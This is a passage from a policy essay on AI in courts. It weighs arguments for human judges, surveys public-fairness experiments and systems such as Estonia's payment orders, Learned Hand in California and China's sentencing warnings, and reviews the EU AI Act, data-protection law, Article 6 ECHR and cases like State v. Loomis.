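These arguments all assume a careful judge with time to listen. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that this assumption can support a general right to a human decision. He considers accuracy, participation, reasons, individual treatment and effects on other people, and finds that none of them fully justifies such a right. He writes that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". He suggests instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would require the state to show that its system is accurate and treats people equally.

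The right Huq proposes would be more useful to a defendant than a right to a human decision alone, since a human decision can be careless or prejudiced. But it depends on audits that few defendants could carry out or pay for. It also doesn't answer the argument about conscience, because however well a machine is calibrated, nobody has to answer to their own conscience for its verdict.

Insisting on a human judge may leave people with no hearing at all, which should trouble anyone who values hearings. In a 2016 review of the civil courts in England and Wales, Briggs found that their main weakness was poor access for small and moderate claims, because lawyers cost too much and a losing party may have to pay the other side's costs. AI now drafts such claims in seconds for little or nothing, and he expects a "tsunami" of them. Suppose that a court can decide 1,000 claims a year and that new claims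 rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year. After four years, 2,000 people are waiting, and a new claimant joins a two-year queue.

More judges would also shorten the queue. Briggs thinks taxpayers are unlikely to fund them, partly because the backlog in the criminal courts will come first. Whether to fund them is a political choice, and a government could use cheap machines as an excuse not to. People who can afford lawyers and private arbitrators might then still get human attention, while software decided everyone else's cases.

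### What people think is fair

Courts also depend on losers being willing to accept the result. Sumption claims that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments relevant to this claim.

In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read a story about a man called John Smith. Depending on the version, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail on a drugs charge, or a short sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery. He lost in every version. The story presented the decision-maker, either a human or an algorithm, as highly competent. John either got a hearing or did not, and the decision either followed a flowchart that anyone could check or came from a process too complex to describe. Participants then rated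 the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

| Average change in fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm in place of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Decision that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The preference for human judges is real but modest. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, if we compared one person who read about a human judge with another who read about an algorithm, the first would give the higher rating about 57% to 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

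In the second experiment, the combination of a hearing and a decision that people could understand raised ratings about as much as using an algorithm lowered them. Chen and colleagues accordingly found no significant difference between an algorithm with both features and a human judge with neither. But both features helped human judges at least as much, so if every court offered them, people would still rate human judges higher, by about as much as before.

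The gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for manslaughter. This order fits Briggs's guess, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The story affected the ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided. The algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence for manslaughter averaged about 4.4 for fairness, while the human arbitrator who refused his refund averaged about 3.6. Participants may have been rating whether John deserved to lose as well as how the decision was made.

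Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred humans. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The belief that the judge understood John accounted for 12%, and the belief that John had a chance to speak for only 2%. If these estimates are right, much of the preference comes from doubts about quality that a good record could remove, and Sumption's point about empathy explains a small part of it. But the estimates rest on strong assumptions that nobody can test with these data. The participants were also judging a stranger's case in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

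In a follow-up study, the same three researchers and two others tested a mixed procedure, in which a human reviews an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. Adding the human removed the gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, who may have less reason to trust either the judge or the algorithm.

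### Seeming fair and being fair

A decision has perceived legitimacy if people accept the court's right to make it, and actual legitimacy if the court deserves that acceptance. In the 2026 experiments, a brief glance from a judge gave the algorithm much of the perceived legitimacy but added almost nothing to its actual legitimacy. The researchers use the term "human-washing" for the risk that nominal oversight can make a flawed process look fair. A government that wanted only public acceptance could get it at little cost by paying a few judges to sign whatever a program produced.

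Public perception still matters. Research in legal psychology has found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so an unpopular court may have more trouble enforcing its orders. But neither the abstract nor the article reports a test of whether losing parties would disobey a machine. Opinions can also change. In a 1969 American poll, 26% of respondents approved of in vitro fertilisation and 62% disapproved. Volokh notes that by 1978, 60% approved and 28% disapproved. The shift shows how far familiarity can move opinion, though people can also get used to something unjust.

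### Could the parties simply agree?

Two companies that disagree about an unpaid invoice could agree to let a machine decide. Volokh expects AI judging to be tried first in arbitration, where the parties choose a private decision-maker instead of going to court. Each company gives up a human hearing only for itself, can pay for advice and could have insisted on a human decision-maker. Mercy is hardly relevant to such a dispute. The main loss is to everyone else, because courts cannot use disputes that go to private arbitration to develop the law.

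Consent means less when one side writes the terms. John Smith had to take his camera dispute to arbitration because the retailer's conditions of sale required it, and few real customers read such conditions or could change them. Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and endorse a program that decides them acceptably. Their endorsement would be good evidence that the program was fair, but it would not mean that John had consented to it.

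A debtor who never answers a claim has not agreed to let a machine decide it, but courts already make orders against such debtors, who have not agreed to a sheriff either. Those orders are tolerable because the debtor had notice and can ask the court to recall its decision. *AI machines 'could soon make legally binding decisions' in UK* (Montgomery, 2023) reports that Vos set similar conditions for machine decisions in 2023: the parties should know which decisions machines make, and should always be able to appeal to a human judge. For small undefended debts, those safeguards could largely take the place of consent, though they are less useful to a debtor who doesn't open his letters.

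Vos has also said, in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, that some people may prefer a machine to take the emotion out of decisions about child custody. Separated parents might well feel that way after years of argument. They can give up their own hearing, but the court also has to consider the interests and views of their child, who has not agreed to let a machine decide.

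Consent is weakest as an answer when someone faces a criminal charge. Suppose a man in custody can have a machine trial on Monday or wait six months for a judge. He may choose Monday even if he is innocent and would much prefer a judge. He would understand the choice, but the threat of six more months in a cell would make it far from free. A court could reduce the pressure by letting the machine decide only in his favour, so that it could grant bail but would have to leave any refusal to a sheriff. Even then, the complainer, whose safety the bail test protects, would have had no say in whether the machine was used.

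## Where do machines already decide or draft court decisions?

In private arbitration, people can already come close to having a machine settle their dispute. In courts, software mostly prepares work that a person then approves. The table places several systems, as of early October 2026, on the six-step scale from clerical help to a binding decision. The two Californian courts use a research and drafting tool for judges called Learned Hand, from a company of the same name. The last column covers only accuracy tests with publicly available results.

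| Jurisdiction | Task | Step | Human role | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Payment orders for debts that nobody contests | Clerical help, close to a draft | A court official can issue the order | None known for accuracy, though a review praises its efficiency |
| United States, private arbitration | Awards in some construction disputes | Draft | An arbitrator checks the draft award | None known |
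| Los Angeles | Research, summaries and tentative rulings on civil motions | Research to draft | The judge must review and edit any draft | None |
| Riverside, California | Research memos in civil and probate cases | Research | Court attorneys prepare the memos and a judge decides | None |
| China | Finding similar earlier cases | Research | The judge decides how to use them | None known |
| China | Warnings about unusual sentences | Recommendation | The judge can keep the sentence | None known |
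| Scotland | Transcription, summary and translation | Clerical help to summary | Staff can override the software, and judges decide | None known |

### Estonia's payment orders

In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice denies that there was ever a project "or even an ambition" to build a robot judge. The ministry did want to automate procedural steps, including some procedural decisions. Many articles about AI in court nevertheless say that Estonia has, or is building, a robot judge. The story goes back to a *Wired* article of 25 March 2019, which the ministry calls misleading. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the article's claim that the ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to design a machine for small claims. Vasdani's *Estonia set to introduce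 ‘AI judge’ in small claims court* (2019) told Canadian lawyers that the machine would decide disputes worth less than €7,000.

Estonia does use software heavily in a much simpler procedure, the payment order, introduced in 2006. A creditor claims up to €8,000 on an electronic form. The court sends the debtor a demand, and the debtor normally has 15 days to object. If the debtor objects, the fast procedure ends and the claim can go before a judge in the ordinary way. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues an order that the creditor can enforce. The court's computer system handles most of the forms and notices, and an official who ranks below a judge can issue the order. The system is closer to a program for calculating expenses in the Walls case than to a language model.

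Courts have reason to spend little of judges' time on these claims because there are so many of them. County courts had 45,566 payment-order applications in 2020, compared with 33,658 other civil matters, and 152 judges, according to figures NJORD Law Firm takes from the courts' yearbook. If each application took an hour and a judge worked 1,700 hours a year, the applications would occupy about 27 judges, more than a sixth of the total. An assessment by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) suggests that the payment-order procedure is efficient enough to have made Estonia's separate small-claims procedure less important.

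Estonia's expedited payment-order procedure works badly when a debtor has a good defence but doesn't raise it. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges found the procedure unsuitable for consumer credit, after many claims came from lenders who had not followed the rules on responsible lending. The payment-order form doesn't show whether a lender asked if the borrower could afford the loan, whereas in an ordinary case the lender has to produce evidence that a judge can check. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, has said the procedure needs revising.

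These claims had looked ideal for automation. Even software that worked perfectly could have helped turn irresponsible loans into enforceable orders, because the fault was in what the procedure required. A Scottish sheriff, who is not allowed to think up defences for a debtor who does not respond, could easily make the same kind of order without software.

### An arbitrator that drafts the award

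In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that runs arbitrations, launched an "AI Arbitrator" for certain construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. Lord Pentland, head of the Scottish judiciary, outlines how it works in his speech *Lord President's address to the Royal Faculty of Procurators* (2026).

1. Both sides submit their documents, such as the contract, emails, invoices and photographs.
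2. The software identifies what the subcontractor has to prove: perhaps that the builder ordered the extra work, that the subcontractor did it, and that the price was the agreed one.
3. It matches the evidence to each of these points, so that an email from the site manager might go under the first.
4. It sets the claims and evidence in their legal framework.
5. It asks the parties whether they agree with this analysis.
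6. Once they agree, it drafts an award.
7. A human arbitrator checks the draft before issuing it.

A court's drafting tool usually has nothing like the fifth step. If the software has overlooked the site manager's email, the subcontractor can point this out before there is a decision. But in Suttle and Lillis's experiments, one model changed its decision far more often when the conversation included its own first answer. The risk may be smaller with the association's software, because the parties comment on an analysis rather than a decision, but somebody should still test whether this step favours the more insistent party.

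Human review matters more in arbitration than in a trial court because American courts usually can't set aside an award for errors of fact or law. They can set one aside for reasons such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding her powers. The subcontractor did agree to arbitrate, but if the arbitrator approves a bad draft, he will probably be bound by it.

### Learned Hand in California

In February 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County gave six civil judges access to Learned Hand, an AI program. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reports that the program condenses hundreds of pages of motions and uses samples of a judge's writing to draft tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California court shows the parties so that they can argue against it at the hearing. The contract costs a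 little over $300,000 and runs into early 2027.

The court has enough work to want help. According to a release by Learned Hand, it receives about 1.2 million new cases a year and has nearly 600 judicial officers, or roughly 2,000 cases for each officer. In the same release, the presiding judge promises that the tool will not compromise the independence of judicial decisions.

It is unclear whether the software has been used on live cases. In March the newspaper reported that judges had started using it. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, published in May, quotes a court spokesperson as saying that the court tested the tool on motions judges had already decided, and that it was "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into use. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and the court would not tell reporters whether plaintiffs knew that it was testing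 the tool on their cases.

A party who loses can argue against a tentative ruling and later appeal, just as if a law clerk had drafted it, but may not be able to find out that software was involved. The court's policy requires disclosure only when a document is written entirely with generative AI. Judges must edit the tool's drafts before adopting them, so on a plain reading, the policy would not require disclosure for the edited rulings.

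Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, says that "Deep Verify" checks every sentence of a draft against its sources, and judges can follow links to those sources. This should catch many fabricated citations. But if the draft omits an argument made in a 300-page motion, it will have no link to that argument, so a judge who checks every link may still miss it.

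Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, worries that judges will read the draft before forming their own view. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, likewise expects the draft to become a "reference point" even for a judge who rejects it. The anchoring experiments make this plausible, although they tested numbers and not draft rulings. Tests on decided motions can show how often the tool agrees with judges, but not how much its drafts influence them, because those judges ruled without seeing the drafts. To measure that influence, the court would have to show judges the drafts in a random half of new motions and compare the rulings with those in the other half, much as the researchers in Wisconsin did with the PSA.

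Riverside County is running a smaller trial under a $10,000 agreement. Seven court attorneys can use the tool, mainly for research memos, and the court says it does not use the tool for tentative rulings. The court's chief executive told CalMatters that there were no set criteria for expanding the trial. Los Angeles plans quarterly reviews against the standards it applies to law clerks, but did not detail how it would measure them. CalMatters also reported in May that the company tests for bias and accuracy but had not published the results.

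Michigan's Supreme Court has gone further, at least in the kinds of cases involved. Since the summer of 2025, it has used the software to review applications for permission to appeal in both criminal and civil cases. A refusal often ends the case. During an earlier pilot, staff compared the tool's work with the court's own work on past cases, according to Learned Hand (2025). This is a sensible test, and the public would benefit from seeing the results.

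California could move the same way. The Los Angeles contract allows the court to use the tool on criminal motions to exclude evidence, motions from convicted people seeking relief, and petitions alleging racial bias in a conviction or sentence, though the court says no such use has begun. In Riverside, Klapper asked which motions caused staff "the most pain". For criminal matters, court officials suggested those with the longest paper records, including challenges to death sentences. Long files are a good reason to want summaries, but the people in those cases often have the most to lose from a bad summary.

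In August 2026 Clio, which sells software to law firms, hired the legal AI developer Pablo Arredondo to lead its expansion into courts, as LawNext's *Pablo Arredondo, Casetext Cofounder and Legal AI Pioneer, Joins Clio* (2026) reports. By the start of October Clio had announced that it was acquiring Learned Hand, according to Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand*. A judge and the lawyers on one side of a case may therefore soon rely on the same supplier. This may be harmless, but courts will want to know who can see a judge's unfinished drafts.

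### Similar cases in China

Chinese courts use software to make judges' decisions more consistent. Since 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar earlier cases before deciding certain disputes, including those with no clear rule. The software compares the facts of the new case with a large database of judgments and ranks the closest matches. If a party relies on one of the Supreme People's Court's official "guiding cases", the judge must explain in the judgment why they did or did not follow it.

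Other systems compare a judge's draft sentence with the sentences given in similar cases. If most people convicted of similar thefts got between eight and 14 months and a judge drafts a sentence of 20, the software flags the difference, and the judge can change the sentence or keep it. Strikaitė-Latušinskaja describes this kind of "abnormal judgment warning". In some courts the warning reportedly also goes to a supervising judge, which would make it harder to ignore. The offender can appeal against the sentence, but is unlikely to learn if a warning led the judge to raise it, for example from six months to eight.

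Such a warning measures how far a sentence is from earlier ones, which may themselves be wrong. An American version in the 1990s would have flagged the judges who thought the guidelines' treatment of crack cocaine was unjust. A careless sentence and one that fits an unusual offender would also trigger the same warning. If judges want to avoid explaining themselves, they will first stop tailoring sentences to unusual offenders.

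China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place. The Shenzhen court that Liu and Li studied nonetheless uses AI to draft decisions, though they did not test the system's accuracy.

### Scotland's trials

In Scotland, by contrast, the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service was neither using AI for any form of decision-making in the courts nor considering it, according to its April 2025 policy, *Our Approach to the Development of Services Using Artificial Intelligence*. The policy chose transcription, summary and translation as the first areas to explore. In June 2026, Pentland reported proofs of concept, which are small trials to test whether something works, in all three areas. The service was also using AI to help people submit online forms in civil actions, and judges could get training in Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose assistant.

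The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service promises to say clearly whenever it uses AI and to name a "human lead" who answers questions about each system. This is a broader promise than Los Angeles makes. It would help someone like Shaw, whose solicitor could ask whether the sheriff had read the social work report or a machine's summary of it. A summary is harder to challenge than a transcription error if the court keeps the recording, because the solicitor has to notice what the summary leaves out.

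Beyond the uses in the three trials, Pentland thinks AI could sort and prioritise cases and draft decrees and interlocutors, which are a Scottish court's written orders. Drafting an order is the fifth of the six steps, but an order that sets a hearing date matters much less than one that refuses bail.

### Why undefended, low-value and paper-only disputes come first

Each of these features removes part of a judge's work. If the defendant does not respond, nobody has to choose between two accounts of the facts. If the parties rely on documents alone, the software can read everything the judge would, and there is no witness whose manner or answers might matter. A low value limits the harm one mistake can do.

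The economics also favour small claims. Let c be the cost that software saves in each case, e the extra share of cases that it gets wrong compared with a person, and h the average harm of a wrong decision. Automation saves more than it costs if

c > e × h

Suppose software saves £60 of an official's time per case but gets three more cases in every 100 wrong. If each mistake costs someone £1,000, the extra mistakes cost an average of £30 per case, and automation looks worthwhile. If each mistake costs £50,000, the average rises to £1,500 per case, and automation no longer looks worthwhile.

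But the court keeps the £60, while the people harmed by the mistakes bear the £30. In undefended debt cases, nearly all of these people will be debtors, because the court works from the creditor's claim. £1,000 may also matter far more to them than to a lender. And e is hardest to measure in these cases, since a debtor who never answered the claim is unlikely to report a mistake. The Estonian judges found out about the irresponsible loans only because somebody checked beyond what was on the forms.

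Machines may already decide some small claims on their own. Pentland lists systems that do so from the parties' own summaries and produce results that creditors can enforce as judgments. His source is a database from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice that tracks the use of AI in courts. He does not name a country, so after the Estonian story it would be wise to find out which court runs such a system, and under what law, before relying on the example.

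### Two forecasts

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture to Scottish judges in April, Sir Geoffrey Vos (2026) predicted that dedicated programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. He expects that the parties will have to agree to this at first, but that agreement will become automatic once people see how much faster and cheaper a machine is. He cites a French group, Le Club des Juristes, that recommends considering algorithms for personal injury compensation. He thinks calculating damages is largely mechanical once a machine has every relevant recent ruling. The wide spread of damages awards in Liu's experiment is a reason for caution, though a program that could compare past awards might well do much better.

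Vos also thinks that people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after careful public debate and a change in the law. This condition is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because a long wait for a judge can leave even a well-informed party with little choice. Vos sees some of this danger, and warns that courts with large backlogs may adopt machines without properly asking whether they suit the type of case. He would keep humans for final appeals about basic rights and for developing legal principles. He also expects people to need human help to understand and accept a machine's decision.

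Pentland is more cautious about automating the decision itself. He wants AI to take over routine work so that judges have more time for questions that need human judgement, but he insists that they "must not outsource their thinking to an algorithm". He also points out that a judge who finds a precedent that contradicts the parties' submissions may have to let them comment on it before she relies on it. An automated process would need to give the parties the same opportunity. Asking them about its analysis, as the arbitration software does, might be a start.

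His caution applies mainly to the courts. He can imagine most civil disputes bypassing them because private services would be quicker, cheaper and more predictable. Construction adjudication, a fast procedure that began in 1998, aims for a decision within 28 days, and he notes that AI could offer one in 28 seconds. His forecast is arguably more drastic than Vos's in this respect, since machines could end up deciding most civil disputes without any court adopting them.

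## Which decisions does the law reserve for a human?

The Courts Reform (Scotland) Act 2014 gives sheriffs their power to make orders and requires them to have years of legal experience, so software could not take over the office unless the law changed. Most countries have a similar rule, and it is probably the strongest barrier to replacing judges with software. But it doesn't limit how much a sheriff may rely on software before signing an order. Newer rules try to do that. The European Union's laws on AI and personal data are binding, as is the European Convention on Human Rights, but most of what courts have written for their own judges is advice.

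### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's 2024 AI Act allows courts to use AI but classes some uses as "high-risk". Under point 8(a) of Annex III, this class includes software intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The Act does not bind Scottish courts, though companies that sell to courts across Europe may build to its requirements anyway.

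The EU's AI Act comes close to reserving the decision for a human, but only in its preamble. *Recital 61* states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret its articles, but it creates no duty of its own, and the Act's list of banned practices does not include a machine judge. Point 8(a) mentions only systems that assist. In his 2025 speech at Durham, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Vos noted that this definition might cover only systems that advise judges, though he would be surprised if it left out systems that make the decisions. An EU country that wanted software to decide small debts would therefore face demanding conditions under the Act, but arguably no outright ban.

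The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply point 8(a) to particular kinds of court software.

| What the software does | Draft classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes a hearing | Not covered | It records without analysing |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not covered | It organises without evaluating |
| Sorts new claims by type | Exempt | The task is narrow or preparatory |
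| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts she has not addressed | Exempt | It improves work a person has completed |
| Picks precedents to fit the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk | It influences the decision |
| Drafts an order for an undisputed debt | High-risk | It is close to the decision |
| Drafts a judgment | High-risk | It does both tasks in point 8(a) |

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system from the high-risk duties if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, looks for patterns in past decisions or prepares for somebody else's assessment. A developer who relies on an exemption must document why it applies. Software cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate them, for instance by predicting their behaviour. A developer also cannot avoid the duties by dividing a product into parts.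 If one module extracts the facts, another finds similar cases and a third suggests wording for the decision, the Commission would assess them together.

Drafting software produces text before the judge has decided, whereas the exempt checking tool runs afterwards, when it can no longer anchor her first view. The anchoring experiments support treating the two differently. Excluding transcripts and chronologies from the high-risk category is harder to defend. The Commission accepts that a bad transcript can affect someone's fundamental rights, but excludes transcription because its purpose is only to record. A summary that selects the key arguments may well be high-risk, yet a chronology that omitted Shaw's week in hospital would mislead a sheriff as badly as a summary that omitted it.

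The draft also covers some people outside the court. A social worker whom the court instructs to write a report may be acting on its behalf, so an AI tool made for such reports could fall within point 8(a), but a tool made for the accused's solicitor would not. The draft covers private arbitration if the award binds the parties, but not mediation if they remain free to reject the outcome. A separate directive, amended in 2025, gives both sides in an out-of-court consumer dispute the right to know if software is involved in deciding it and to ask for a human to review the outcome.

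None of these classifications is final. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are non-binding by their own terms and leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* gives the Act's oversight requirements for high-risk systems. The person overseeing such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

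Neither article mentions time. A court could buy a compliant drafting tool, train its judges to use it, and then give them two minutes per draft. A lawyer might argue that "support" includes enough time to read, but nobody has tested that argument. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a paper on the legal effect of naming automation bias in the statute, identifies a related weakness. The developer has the duty to enable awareness of the bias, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. The paper also identifies difficulties in enforcing a duty about awareness. A warning on the screen might satisfy that duty without changing what any judge does.

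An amending EU regulation postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including those in courts. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

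### Decisions by software alone

Data protection law already applies to simple programs as well as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

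How far the rule reaches depends largely on the word "solely". If a bank clerk refuses a loan because of a score that another company calculated, a person has formally made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

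Without the ruling, the agency that could explain the score would have had no duty to do so, and the lender could not have explained it. The ruling suggests that a court decision does not always count as human just because a person signs it at the end. However, the case concerned a loan, and its test does not specify how much reliance counts as strong.

A separate EU directive governs personal data in criminal justice. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and at least gives the person a right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because a person in custody may not be able to refuse freely. The word "adverse" arguably allows software to grant bail as long as a judge decides every refusal.

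The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act makes similar changes to the rules for criminal justice. This could be perverse for Shaw, because an automated bail decision that considered his hospital letter would probably face the tighter limits for health data, while one that ignored it might not.

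The 2025 Act defines the boundary better than the GDPR. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying that test has to consider how far profiling produced the decision. But human involvement now makes less difference to whether a decision is lawful. Under the EU rule, a decision without meaningful human involvement is usually unlawful unless an exception applies, whereas under the British rule the person affected is usually entitled to certain safeguards.

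### Must an "independent and impartial tribunal" be human?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights binds the United Kingdom, including Scotland, and the EU's member states. It entitles anyone who faces a criminal charge or has a dispute about civil rights to a fair hearing before "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Its drafters had no reason in 1950 to specify that the tribunal must be human, and the European Court of Human Rights has not settled whether it must be.

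Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report that the right to such a tribunal requires access to a human judge. Her reports carry weight but do not bind courts. Pentland calls this proposition authoritative and asks how to balance it against the need for quick and affordable justice. He also points to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United Kingdom signed in 2024. It covers public authorities, including courts, and calls for oversight and respect for judicial independence. The convention gives some support for human judges but does not expressly grant a right to one.

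The human rights court's case law offers firmer support, though none of it concerned machines. To decide whether a tribunal is independent, the court looks at how its members were appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. In a 2020 case from Iceland, it added that a tribunal by its nature consists of judges chosen on merit for their competence and moral integrity. A program can be competent, but it is unclear what moral integrity would mean for one. A defender of machines could answer that these criteria are means to an end, and that a locked, audited program might resist pressure better than a judge who wants promotion. The defender would still have to explain who may update the program, since that person could change how it decides cases.

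In the Durham speech, Vos concludes that an AI is "probably not properly to be regarded" as an independent and impartial tribunal under Article 6, though he can see both sides. He argues that a machine can only mimic independence because its training and programming dictate its answers. He concedes that upbringing and education shape humans too, but says the crucial difference is emotion, because a machine can't feel empathy or show mercy. That is a serious moral argument for human judges but a weak reading of Article 6, since a judge who felt nothing for either party could still be independent and impartial. His point about training is stronger, because whoever controls the training may have an interest in the cases.

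Vos also worries that if a machine cannot be a tribunal, using machine learning to inform any decision may be a breach. This seems to go too far. A judge who consults a dictionary or a law clerk is still the tribunal, and so is a judge who consults a model, as long as she makes the decision.

Allowing an appeal to a human might not solve the problem. In a 1984 case about a German traffic offence, the human rights court accepted that an administrative body may impose a minor penalty first, as long as the driver can then take the case to a proper tribunal. But in *De Cubber v Belgium*, the same year, it held that an ordinary criminal court must itself satisfy Article 6, even if its decisions can be appealed to a court that does. A government would therefore have a better chance of defending software as an administrative step before court than as a court of first instance. Vos's speech at the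 Old Bailey also left open whether software could make some decisions. He said that human judges must be central to "final justice decisions" and asked which other decisions people should always make, according to the New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026).

### Eric Loomis's sentence

In 2013 the police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and he sent Loomis to prison.

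Loomis argued that the use of a risk score at his sentencing violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because its workings were a trade secret, that it described a group and not him, and that it took account of his sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. The court reasoned that he could verify the answers about his record that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It found the use of sex acceptable because it made the forecasts more accurate.

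The court did limit how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community. The judge must explain the other factors that support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret, that the scores rest on group data and that some studies have raised questions about how they treat minorities.

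These limits are hard to enforce. A judge can nearly always name other factors, and the war-crimes experiment suggests that written reasons may omit what influenced the result. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how much less weight judges should give a score of eight out of ten. The ruling binds only Wisconsin, since the United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. It still settles that courts there may use a score that neither the judge nor the defendant can fully inspect, which Loomis had hoped to change.

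### A judge in Cartagena asks ChatGPT

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT. A mother had asked the courts to make an insurer cover therapy and transport for her autistic son without charging the usual fees. An appeal judge in Cartagena ruled in the boy's favour in January 2023. The ruling included questions the judge had asked ChatGPT, such as whether an autistic child was exempt from the fees, and ChatGPT's answers.

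The Constitutional Court held that the judge had not violated due process, because he had already reached and reasoned his decision when he consulted the chatbot. The ruling would have been different if ChatGPT had replaced his reasoning. The court set out principles for judges who use AI, including being open about what they used and taking responsibility for checking it. It also ordered the body that runs Colombia's judiciary to issue guidelines, which that body did that December.

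The judgment therefore stood because the judge had reached his decision before he used the chatbot. This is a sensible test for whether the machine made the decision, but the Shenzhen judges would also pass it when they choose an outcome and then ask a model to justify it. The test also depends heavily on the judge's own account. The Cartagena judge had published his prompts, but other judges may not. A judge who hides the chatbot's part is much less likely to face a constitutional challenge than one who discloses it in line with the court's principle of openness.

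### What courts tell their judges

The guidance for judges in England and Wales, last revised in October 2025, permits AI as a secondary tool. It suggests uses such as summarising text and drafting emails, but advises against relying on public chatbots for legal research or analysis. Judges should not enter confidential information into a public chatbot, and they remain personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. They generally don't have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a losing party may never learn that the judge used AI.

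UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts worldwide in December 2025. Their standards for institutions go further than those in the English guidance. Under the UNESCO guidelines, individual judges should check what AI produces, and courts should assess a system before adopting it, make it auditable and keep decisions under human control. No court has to follow the guidelines, but a country without its own rules can use them as a starting point.

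Since September 2025, rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court has required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a local policy on its use. The policy must protect confidential information, require users to check accuracy, and require disclosure when material for the public consists entirely of AI output. This last requirement explains the narrow disclosure policy in Los Angeles. The policy covers judges only in work outside their adjudicative role, such as writing emails and press releases. For judging itself, including drafting rulings, California has an advisory standard, partly out of respect for judicial independence.

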